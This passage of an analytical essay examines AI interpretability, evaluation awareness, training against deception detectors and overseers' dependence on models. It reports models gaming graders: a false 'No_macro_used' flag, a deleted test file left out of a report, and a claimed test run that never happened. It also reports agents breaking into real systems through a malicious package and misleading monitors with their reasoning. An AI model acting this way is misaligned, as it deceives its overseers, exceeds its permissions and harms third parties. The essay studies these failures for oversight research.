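To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random word fragments from each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. As a check, they applied the same method to 50 transcripts of real coding work. It flagged two (4%), and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 standard tests, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in what it wrote.

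A rate just above 5% means little, because the method flags a transcript if any of its 50 explanations mentions a test. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test in one explanation out of 1,000, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts. The background rate is also uncertain. The estimate of two out of 50 is rough, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The higher results are harder to dismiss. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

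When the researchers also rewrote the prompts for eleven tests to make them more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every test. This suggests the measure tracks something real, but it doesn't make 26% a reliable estimate of how often the model recognizes a test. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model's own words revealed it, apparently because 50 random fragments can easily miss a brief remark in a long reply.

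A model's awareness of being tested seems to have some effect on its behaviour. Anthropic found signs of this awareness in 7.6% of Claude Mythos Preview's turns in automated audits, mostly unspoken, and in about 0.3% of its turns in internal use. Researchers then took an early version of the model and suppressed the directions in its activations that represented being tested. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model co-operated more with people trying to misuse it. Suppressing random directions had less effect. Ordinary tests may therefore make this model look somewhat better than it is, although even with the suppression it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models.

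### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

The same assessment describes two training transcripts in which Mythos Preview seemed to reason about its grader without writing that reasoning down. In one, its instructions prohibited macros, a kind of automated script. It used them anyway, and at the top of its script it set an unused variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". NLA explanations at that point described a marker for "potential checkers", "possibly to cheat detection".

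In the other transcript, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file. It then reported that the five tests passed and left out the deletion. The model never mentioned grading in its written reasoning, but NLA explanations referred to a grader at about 10% of the word fragments, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

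A careful reader could have found the misconduct in both transcripts without an NLA. The NLA added evidence of purpose, which makes it harder to explain away a false label or an omission as a mistake. But the NLA may have inferred a motive from the variable's name, just as a human reader might. Sparse autoencoders partly supported this evidence in the second case. They detected features related to knowingly breaking rules, but none for reasoning about a grader, perhaps because the autoencoders were too small. Anthropic describes the phenomenon as rare, and did not test whether the reasoning affected what the model did.

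An artificial experiment on Opus 4.6 does provide some evidence of an effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the model for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the NLA's explanation to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and used the edited version to alter the model's activations, which made odd answers much more common. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce in the public version of the model.

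Similar findings have been reported for later models. In June 2026, Anthropic described evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". An early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and said that the new opponent won "in my runs". According to the NLA's explanation, the model "never actually ran it in the session". That was correct, because the model had no way to run code there.

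Anthropic mostly applied the NLA to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged. The findings therefore show what an NLA can add once somebody is suspicious, but not how often it would catch misconduct that looked normal.

### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a hidden aim if one existed. Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and their audit gives no false positives. If the audit detects 90% of hidden aims, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it detects 15%, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.6%. Overseers who don't know the detection rate can't tell how much a clean result should reassure them.

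The auditing games measure detection rates only for aims that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model, so an aim that emerged gradually might be more spread out and harder to find. On the other hand, researchers trained many of these models not to confess, and a model with an accidental aim may have had no such training. It isn't clear which difference matters more. Even among planted behaviours, the average success rate across AuditBench's tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how researchers had trained the same 14 behaviours into the models.

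Repeating an audit helps if the attempts are independent. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 15% chance of success, would find the aim 96% of the time. But if all twenty used an NLA on a layer that did not reveal the aim, they might all fail.

Audits can also miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 sessions. If a model did something harmful in one session out of 10,000, an audit of that size would have about a two-in-three chance of missing it, while a million sessions of real use would contain about a hundred cases. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents. One was a single trial, out of thousands, in which the model read files outside its test environment.

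Inside access could help here if a model's activations revealed an aim even when the model was not acting on it. The chocolate-recipe model provides some evidence of this, since its NLA explanations sometimes named the Oxford study when the model was asked generic questions. But the AuditBench model that flattered Anthropic's researchers also behaved normally with everyone else, and no tool that used its activations exposed it.

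## Does inspection stay reliable when it guides training?

An audit doesn't change the model, but overseers who find a hidden aim will usually want to remove it. The obvious method is to train the model further until the tool that exposed the aim no longer detects it. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) reports that models trained against deception detectors sometimes stayed honest and sometimes kept deceiving without triggering the detector. This matters for Crozier's argument because inspection removes a subordinate's deniability, but overseers may restore it if they respond carelessly to what they find.

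### Checking a model and retraining it

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models and 100 of them deceive their users. A detector catches 90% of the deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, so it flags 90 deceptive models and 45 honest ones. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 are deceptive, so passing lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 1.2%.

The developer doesn't want to throw away the 135 flagged models, and retrains each one until it passes. Say that each round of retraining has a 60% chance of leaving a model that the detector still flags, a 30% chance of producing an honest model that passes, and a 10% chance of producing a deceptive model that passes. Out of 100 flagged models, the first round yields 30 honest passes and 10 deceptive ones. The second round, on the remaining 60, yields 18 and 6. However many rounds it takes, the passes come in the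 same ratio of three to one, so the share of deceptive models among them is

0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 1/4.

The detector cannot identify which quarter of these models is deceptive, because they all passed it. Someone who knows only that a model passed, and relies on the detector's accuracy on the original models, would estimate the chance of deception at 1.2% when it is 25%.

Retraining has still reduced the number of deceptive models among the original 1,000 from 100 to about 44 (the 10 that the detector missed at the start and about 34 of the retrained ones). This is an improvement if the developer would otherwise have released all 1,000. If it would have shelved the flagged models instead, retraining has increased the number of deceptive models in use from 10 to about 44.

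These percentages are invented, and the result depends on the ratio between the last two. If retraining produced 19 honest models that pass inspection for every deceptive one that does, only 5% of those models would be deceptive. A developer cannot easily learn the real ratio, since that would require a way to recognize deceptive models that pass.

The developer could also discard the flagged models and train new ones from scratch. The 1.2% figure would still hold if each new model had the same independent 10% chance of being deceptive. But training a leading model is very expensive, and a new model made by the same method may well have the same fault. If a method produced deceptive models 90% of the time, nearly half of those that passed would be deceptive, even though nobody had trained against the detector.

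### Concealment that nobody intended

The tobacco factories' maintenance workers guarded their knowledge on purpose, or at least behaved as if they did. Retraining can also leave knowledge hidden, even if no one intends it.

Selecting on inspection results can leave only the faults that inspection misses, even if nobody hides anything. For example, the head of a workshop might inspect the machines every week and dismiss any repairer whose machines have dry bearings. Some repairers neglect bearings and others neglect gearboxes, which the head never opens. None of them knows what the inspection covers. After a year, the repairers who neglected bearings are gone, and the only neglect left is in the gearboxes, where the head can't see it. Retraining changes one model instead of replacing staff, but it selects in a similar way because it keeps whatever changes accompanied a passing result.

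Some models may also conceal things on purpose, as the false label on Mythos Preview's macro suggests. But when a detector stops raising flags, overseers cannot infer from this that the model is hiding something on purpose. They also cannot assume that a model with no reason to hide anything is hiding nothing.

Deliberate concealment is in one way easier to deal with, because people know what they are hiding and a superior can give them a reason to disclose it. Crews at one of the American nuclear plants Bourrier studied put their changes to procedures in writing partly because this got bad procedures fixed quickly. If the concealment resulted from selection, there may be nobody to persuade. The head in the example could promise every repairer an amnesty and still not learn which faults the Friday inspection misses, since the repairers don't know either. A model might likewise be unable to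 report what a detector misses about it, even if its training strongly rewarded candour.

In Crozier's account, subordinates protect the uncertainty that gives them power, but here the overseers create the uncertainty themselves while trying to correct a fault. This is closer to Crozier's vicious circle, in which head office answers each complaint with another rule and makes the original problem worse.

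### Keeping detectors out of training

One remedy is to look at the detector's results but never let them affect the model's training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei (2025) compared interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training so that they can accurately measure what a model has learned. He concluded that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on what interpretability tools show, because this destroys the tools' independence. He added that they should avoid consulting the tools too often during one training run, because each change they make in response leaks a little information about the test into the training. A developer who tries fixes until one passes is, in effect, doing manually what the retraining loop does automatically.

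By April 2026 this was largely Anthropic's policy. Its risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview states that the company does not train against monitors that read the model's activations or its written reasoning (the working notes a model produces before it answers), with two exceptions. Anthropic had filtered some training examples taken from earlier models using a method with access to their reasoning. A technical error had also given the programs that score the model's answers access to its reasoning in about 8% of episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens highly rated answers. The error affected computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic thinks it plausible that this had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets, but doesn't know.

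OpenAI describes a similar restraint. Its training teaches a reasoning model that its written reasoning is a private space where it won't be punished for what it thinks, much as people are not punished for "thought crimes". OpenAI can still read everything in this space but chooses not to penalize it, whereas the screens in Bernstein's phone factory stopped managers from seeing the workers. The arrangement works only if the overseers keep to it even when they dislike what they read.

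AI companies have found it hard to avoid grading models' reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during training, even when they weren't tempted to do it. OpenAI too discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning, and after investigating concluded that the damage was probably slight. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Redwood was harsher about Anthropic's lapses. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* welcomed the company's openness about them, but pointed out that outsiders find it hard to trust a company to handle such technical matters well. The problem seems to have continued, as Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026)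 commentary on the company's August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

These lapses involved written reasoning, which scoring programs can read by mistake because it is ordinary text. They are less likely to read activations by mistake. Activations may also be more important to protect than written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models write down less of what they compute, overseers lose more if their activation detectors stop working.

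### What the restraint costs

Overseers who follow this rule cannot directly reward or penalize what they see. If a detector shows that the model that reported it could not find a software fault had in fact found it and left it out, that may be the only evidence that the report was not an honest failure. The rule therefore prevents the most direct correction in cases like this, where outward behaviour gives overseers little guidance.

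It also weakens the advantage a superior normally gains from watching. In the earlier bargaining example, watching lowered the price of a repair because the head could fine a repairer for refusing. A head who had promised never to act on such observations could not threaten that fine.

Not everyone accepts that inspection must become less reliable when it guides training. All training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want, and it isn't obvious that a measure taken from activations must be worse than one taken from answers. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, says it halved one language model's hallucinations (invented facts) through training informed by interpretability. *The Obfuscation Atlas* itself concludes that, with suitable settings, deception detectors are a workable training signal for tasks where models tend to exploit their graders. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire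 about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, although that does not mean OpenAI plans to train its models this way.

A developer could compromise by training on one detector and keeping another in reserve. In the retraining example, 25% of the retrained models that passed were deceptive. Screening those models with a second, equally accurate detector would reduce that share to about 3.4%. But this assumes that the two detectors' mistakes are independent. Detectors built from similar examples may well miss the same models, and a developer would need known cases of deception to find out whether they do. The second detector would also be useful only until somebody retrained a model to pass it.

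### Repairing the cause

When a detector flags a fault, overseers can find out what produced the behaviour and change that, instead of training on the detector's verdict or leaving the fault alone.

NLA explanations led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to the half-translated training examples behind the Russian replies from early versions of Opus 4.6. To check that the references to Russian were more than a reaction to the word "vodka", the researchers replaced it with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. In each of five conversations where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the explanations kept mentioning the language it would switch to and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

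If they had instead penalized the model whenever an NLA explanation mentioned Russian, they might have stopped the Russian replies, or they might only have stopped the explanations from mentioning Russian, leaving the habit and the faulty examples in place. Searching the training data for the cause was less risky, because if the NLA had been wrong, they would have found nothing and the NLA would have been no less reliable afterwards. Developers who correct faulty examples can also use the same NLA to check the result, because they have not trained the model to satisfy it.

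Researchers can sometimes work in the other direction, from the data to the behaviour. The Allen Institute for AI and Goodfire traced unwanted changes in the behaviour of the institute's openly available Olmo model to individual training examples. One change, which nobody had thought to test for, was a greater willingness to write stories on a bizarre theme. They could trace these changes because the training data was open and showed which of two responses was preferred in each example.

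Anthropic's April assessment describes how the company tries to limit the leak that Amodei warned about. The company keeps its audits and monitoring as the final test. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simpler test that reproduces it, use that test to compare possible fixes, and take the data for the fix from a third source. In one case, Claude refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff showed that certain stylistic features of the prompts caused the refusals, and corrected an imbalance in other training data without training on any safety research requests. Fixing the tendency to blackmail took several months.

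Training a model on cases too similar to a test can improve its results on that test without improving its behaviour more generally. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, as quoted on the website The Continuity Project, describes training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of the company's tests. Misbehaviour on that test fell, but scores on separate automated audits did not improve. Anthropic called such methods risky because they "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without doing much to reduce it. This is the retraining problem in a real model, and it arose without any detector that read activations. The company noticed only because it had kept the other audits out of the training process.

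After seeing destructive shortcuts and attempts to gain extra permissions in early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks that penalized both. The tasks did not copy the settings where the behaviour had occurred, so any later improvement in those settings would be evidence that the training had generalized. The tasks also gave no reward for finishing the job. Such a reward might have encouraged the model to misbehave less visibly.

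All of this takes longer than retraining until a flag disappears, and it works only if somebody can find the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written after Claude models had broken into real computer systems, says that lasting progress requires understanding how misalignment arises. Until then, overseers may have to leave a known fault in place. For example, Anthropic has deliberately not tried to correct its models' tendency towards whistleblowing, because it has not done the work needed to find the cause.

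## What leverage would a fully readable model keep?

If interpretability research succeeded completely, overseers could find out within minutes what a model had noticed, what it had tried and why it had stopped. The model that reported it could not find a software fault could no longer blame the problem's difficulty if it had searched half-heartedly. But its leverage could still be as high as the smaller of two quantities that reading the model does not directly change: *L*, the overseers' loss if nobody does the work, and *R*, the extra cost of getting the work done elsewhere.

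Complete understanding of a model would sometimes give people a manual for doing its work, which would lower *R*. For example, if a model turned out to sort invoices by three simple rules, a programmer could put the rules into an ordinary program and stop using the model. Most of what a large model does probably can't be reduced to so few rules. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each word fragment performs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce it, and a person doing one per second without a break would need over 6,000 years. A description in terms of concepts would be much shorter and might teach people a good deal, but someone who understands how the model found a fault in ten minutes may still need a day to find the next one themselves.

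### Work that developers need

AI companies are a good place to look for this dependence because they have the best access to their models' internals and use the models heavily. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses the company's agent, Codex. In June 2026, the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much text and code with AI as in November 2025.

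Heavy use of AI agents doesn't show how much a company would lose by stopping, since people also make heavy use of tools that are merely convenient. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the figure was 23% in March, but researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success varied widely by type of work, with estimated rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

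Google DeepMind's agents also need help. About 88% of its code changes still required a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). But *L* and *R* depend on how much people need the agents, which this figure doesn't measure. Google's engineers may find the agents hard to do without even if they often have to help them.

A survey in OpenAI's November report comes closer to measuring *L*. The 101 respondents said what share of their team they would give up in return for using frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. Nobody had to make the trade, so that figure may be too high. It also reflects the combined value of all such agents, and losing one model would matter much less if another could take over.

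Estimates of how much AI has sped up research disagree. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, estimated that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If AI assistance explained all of it, six months of such progress would take more than eleven months without it. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment and that gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to other research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in October. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November the head of Google DeepMind was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's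 progress. *L* could therefore range from modest to very large, and it probably differs between companies.

Dependence can also grow because people stop doing the work themselves. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report published in September under the same main title, several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments say attendance has fallen. One team has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. That is a sensible use of its time, but a researcher who wanted to return to human help would now find less of it, so *R* has risen although the agents did nothing to raise it.

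Overseers also depend on models to review what other models do. After several Claude models broke into real computer systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken one person about 77 working years. A perfect interpretability tool would make each transcript quicker to review, but a person or a model would still have to review them all.

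### Copies, old versions and rivals

Overseers who hold a model's weights can run two copies of it, restore last year's version, retrain it, or switch to a rival's model. A workshop head who fell out with a skilled repairer couldn't copy him or restore an earlier version of him. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* cites a report that some Google DeepMind staff may use Anthropic's coding agent, although Google makes its own coding models. In Emerson's terms, these options are all other suppliers, and they are the strongest reason to expect a model to have less leverage than a human expert.

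Copies help most when failure is a matter of chance. Suppose an agent completes 46% of tasks. If it has a 46% chance on every task, and each attempt is independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of five copies will complete a given task. If it always completes the same 46% of tasks, four extra copies add nothing. An agent that stops early because of a habit it learned in training is closer to the second case, since every copy has the same habit.

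Replacing one of the tobacco workers was useless only because they had a union. Replacing one copy of a model could be just as useless even if the copies never communicate, because they may all behave the same way. Crozier's technical engineers behaved alike across France because they held the same position, and identical models given the same task have even more in common.

Going back to an older version of a model helps if the fault is recent and the older version can do the job. But overseers depend most on a new model for the tasks its older version can't do.

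Complete comprehension would make the most difference to retraining. A head who knew exactly why a repairer was being slow still couldn't edit the repairer, but researchers can already change some of a model's answers by replacing one concept in its activations with another. If overseers could also identify the computation that made a model abandon its search, they might be able to change only that computation. *R* would then fall to the cost of the correction. This is an exception to the rule that watching a subordinate leaves dependence unchanged, although it relies on being able to edit what one sees. Such an edit would also help only if the model already had the skill to do the work and wasn't using it.

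In August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's new model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure environments, so it had to do without the model for some purposes. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

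OpenAI concludes that computing power will be put to other uses when a developer introduces new controls. This makes restrictions easier to accept, because expensive chips don't stand idle. But the figures track only what researchers trained and experimented on. They show that computing power stayed in use, but not whether the other models could do Astra's work.

Replacing a model does not help when the alternatives share its fault. In the test described earlier, every production Claude model that Anthropic tried guessed at login details when it had no password, so a customer who objected could not have avoided the problem by choosing another Claude model. Switching developers may help but is not guaranteed to, because several companies have reported that their models broke into outside systems during tests. These incidents may have different causes, but developers use similar methods, which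 could produce similar faults.

Models can be much more likely to fail together if their faults share a cause. Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of handling some kind of task badly. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three do is 0.8%. If one common feature of their training is responsible, it is 20%. Overseers who fully understood the models could tell which situation they were in, but they would still have only those three models to choose from.

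The time it takes to replace a model also adds to its leverage. Suppose a company loses $1 million a day while a system is down, and the AI agent that maintains the system won't repair it. A rival's model would do the job just as well, but the security staff need four days to test it before they can give it access. *R* is at least $4 million. If the staff had tested the rival model beforehand, *R* would be close to zero. Like the factory's spare machine, a tested substitute limits leverage only if someone has paid for it in advance.

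### Checking the result

Overseers can sometimes ignore what happened inside a model because they can check what it produced. In October 2026, one of OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

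A proof in Lean spells out every step. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. Mathematicians still need to make sure that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture, but that is much easier than following the argument. To deceive them about the proof's validity, a model would have needed to get a false step past the kernel.

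Without such a check, errors get through more easily. In an account of GPT-5's scientific work, OpenAI warned that the model sometimes produced plausible but incorrect proofs, and advised expert oversight for this reason. The company released a batch of mathematical results on October 6, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

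This kind of trust is possible when a result is much easier to check than to produce, and when the check covers everything that matters about it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is an answer. A simulator can test a new chip layout, and a compressed file is good if it unpacks into the original. Software is a mixed case because tests catch many errors but cover only the behaviour someone thought to test. Mythos Preview also once deleted a test file that its solution had broken.

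Other work can't be checked this way. A recommendation about which research to pursue may take years to prove right or wrong, and even then nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out. According to OpenAI, people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers also criticize the agents' judgement. A persuasive but poor answer could also do a great deal of damage in this kind of work.

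Overseers can run software that a model says it has repaired, but they have no result to check when it says it couldn't find the fault. Occasionally a model can prove that a task is impossible, but usually overseers have only its word. Interpretability would therefore be especially valuable when a model reports failure, because that is when a repairer can most easily deny holding back.

A correct result can also come from unacceptable conduct. The break-ins that Anthropic investigated happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret string, the flag. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It spent much of the session trying to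 register an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

The session ended before the model found the flag. If the model had found it, the flag would have been easy to verify, and a grader that checked only the flag would have recorded a success.

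Where overseers can fully check a result, they can accept it from a model they don't trust, or from a rival's model they know nothing about, which lowers *R*. They still depend on a model if it is the only one that can produce the result, and they may also come to depend on whatever does the checking. Lean's kernel is an ordinary program that nobody can persuade, but many checks of AI agents use another language model. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, they missed the incident because the model's written reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring.

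### Is anyone bargaining?

Crozier's maintenance workers had wages, careers and a union to protect, and they expected to stay in the factory long enough to benefit from being seen as indispensable. A model earns no wages and often starts a task with no memory of the last one. If it has nothing to gain from a concession, it might not use its leverage.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the four incidents somewhat supports this view. In each incident, a single model was pursuing its assigned task, and Anthropic found no coordination with other agents, no other aims and no attempt to conceal what the model had done. Anthropic attributes the models' behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

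In one incident, an internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down on schedule, then attacked unrelated systems nearby. Anthropic later replayed the transcript with an added instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay began near the point where the target disappeared, the model ended the task within four turns every time. It had apparently been trying to finish an exercise it had no approved way to leave, since a model holding out for a concession would have had little reason to accept the offer.

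Mythos 5 similarly tended to continue what it was already doing. When researchers reminded it which systems it was allowed to access, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% if three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. A model acting strategically might ignore a reminder, but it is hard to see why the reminder would lose its effect so quickly.

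However, a strategy in Crozier's sense need not be conscious, so training could make a model act strategically even though it has no career to protect. In reinforcement learning, a model may sometimes earn a high score by managing the grader's impression of it, which would strengthen the habit. This would produce something like the apparent reasoning about graders in Mythos Preview's activations.

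Mythos 5's statements during the PyPI incident are harder to attribute to momentum alone. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. At one point it wrote that PyPI's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet", but one action later it decided they were probably part of the exercise. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received, one output at a time, the copies classed 79% as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such signs in about 1% of its actions.

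Anthropic also interrupted the transcript to ask the model whether its actions might be doing real harm. The model said they might in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. This resembles a subordinate who tells colleagues one thing and the boss another. Anthropic describes the effect as not large, and it has other possible explanations. For example, the promise of privacy might have suggested to the model that something was wrong, making real harm seem more likely.

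The model's statements also had surprisingly little connection with its actions. Just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, researchers inserted evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

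A perfect interpretability tool would show whether the model doubted its own claim that its surroundings were simulated, and whether that doubt had any influence. Current tools give only a hint. Among 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, NLA explanations indicated that the surroundings were real in 44, or 19%. Other explanations described the model as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so an NLA could have produced that description from the text alone. The experiments with inserted evidence suggest that the model might have gone ahead with or without such doubt.

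The evidence that training taught the model to reason this way is also incomplete. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training transcripts. If training had been rewarding them, one would expect them to become more frequent as it went on, but they did not. Anthropic found no single root cause, though adding more training tasks designed to improve alignment did reduce the bias.

Seven runs are too few to show that models don't conceal things. If a model tried to hide its actions in a third of such runs, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no attempt in seven independent runs, and these seven were not fully independent because four were repeats of a single exercise. They also exclude an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic was still analysing at the end of August, where Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given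 it internet access. The runs also gave the models little opportunity for the conduct that most interested Crozier, the secrecy that kept the factory dependent on its maintenance workers for years. A model might do something comparable by writing software that only it could maintain, but it would have no reason to do so in an exercise that lasts about a day.

The evidence so far fits a model that works to finish its task and sometimes describes that work misleadingly. Crozier's theory holds that the maintenance workers tried to keep others dependent on them, and there is no sign that the models did this. That could change with models that work for longer, remember more or are trained differently.

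### Dependence without a bargainer

A model can constrain its overseers without trying to get anything from them, if they depend on it. Similarly, a town with only one bridge may send heavy lorries on a detour, pay for weekly inspections and keep putting off repairs that would close the road, because it needs the bridge.

The bargaining example from the tobacco workshop also applies to a faulty model. Suppose again that *L* is 3,000 and *R* is 2,500. A bargainer who splits the difference evenly gets a concession worth 1,250. Now suppose nobody is bargaining, but the model has a fault that does some damage each time it completes the job. Overseers who care only about the total cost will keep using the model as long as the damage is below 2,500. They might accept damage of 2,000, more than the bargainer obtained, because they can't negotiate with a fault.

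Understanding the model would still help them. If they believed the damage was 500 when it was 2,700, an accurate reading would show them that they should switch. It might also show them how to repair the fault. But if the damage was 2,000 and they had no quick repair, they would keep using the model even though they knew exactly what was wrong.

Anthropic's newer models show the problem on a small scale. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic calls the lower rate concerning, although it is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. It relies partly on monitors and filters to contain the remaining harmful behaviour. This may be reasonable, because the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied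 in depth. But people also make this kind of accommodation for something they need, as the town does when it keeps lorries off the bridge.

Developers do sometimes accept the loss instead. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The pause did not cover the agents that researchers use every day. Giving those up would probably be a larger loss each month. In mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person in the research organization worked, and by the time of OpenAI's November report the average was 5.7 per researcher.

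## Who holds the information once models can be read?

Crozier's claim that parallel power grows as its sources become rarer could apply to AI companies. Even if tools can translate a model's activations, somebody has to choose which layer to read, decide which explanations to believe and interpret them for other people. Managers, regulators and the public would depend on whoever does this.

### Researchers and the executives they advise

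A reply of a thousand word fragments gives a thousand NLA explanations for a single layer, and the executive who decides whether to release the model might see three of them on a slide. If the NLA wrongly mentions deception in one explanation out of 1,000, and its errors are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one explanation of an honest reply of this length mentions deception. The analyst who picks the explanations could usually find something alarming if they wanted to delay the release, or could leave out something real to avoid an argument.

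Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guard against this by reading for themes and repetition, but an executive can't easily tell whether an analyst has done so, and can't always wait to see who was right. The researchers also point out that nobody can check an NLA's measurements of evaluation awareness against the truth, because a model's underlying beliefs can't be observed. An analyst who misses something can blame the tool, much as a repairer can blame the machine.

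Executives also tend to get their information as summaries, and the automated agent's summaries missed two of the three saboteurs that Bowman caught.

It is less clear that this gives interpretability researchers leverage. A model works just as well if nobody has read it, whereas a stopped cigarette machine makes nothing until somebody repairs it. In Emerson's terms, executives depend on the researchers only to the extent that they want models read.

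Suppose each week's delay to a release costs $10 million, and the interpretability team refuses to approve the model. If the company's rules don't require the team's approval, the executive can release the model anyway and lose only the team's reading of it, which may be worth nothing to them. If the rules do require approval, the executive has to negotiate or find another team to review the model. An outside team that needed two weeks to learn the tools would cost $20 million in delay, so the company's own team could win a concession worth up to that amount.

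The team's power in the second case comes mostly from the rule. The supervisors who authorized repairs at the nuclear plants Bourrier studied had the same kind of power. A company might reasonably accept the team having this power, because without such a rule the people who understand a model best may be unable to stop its release.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

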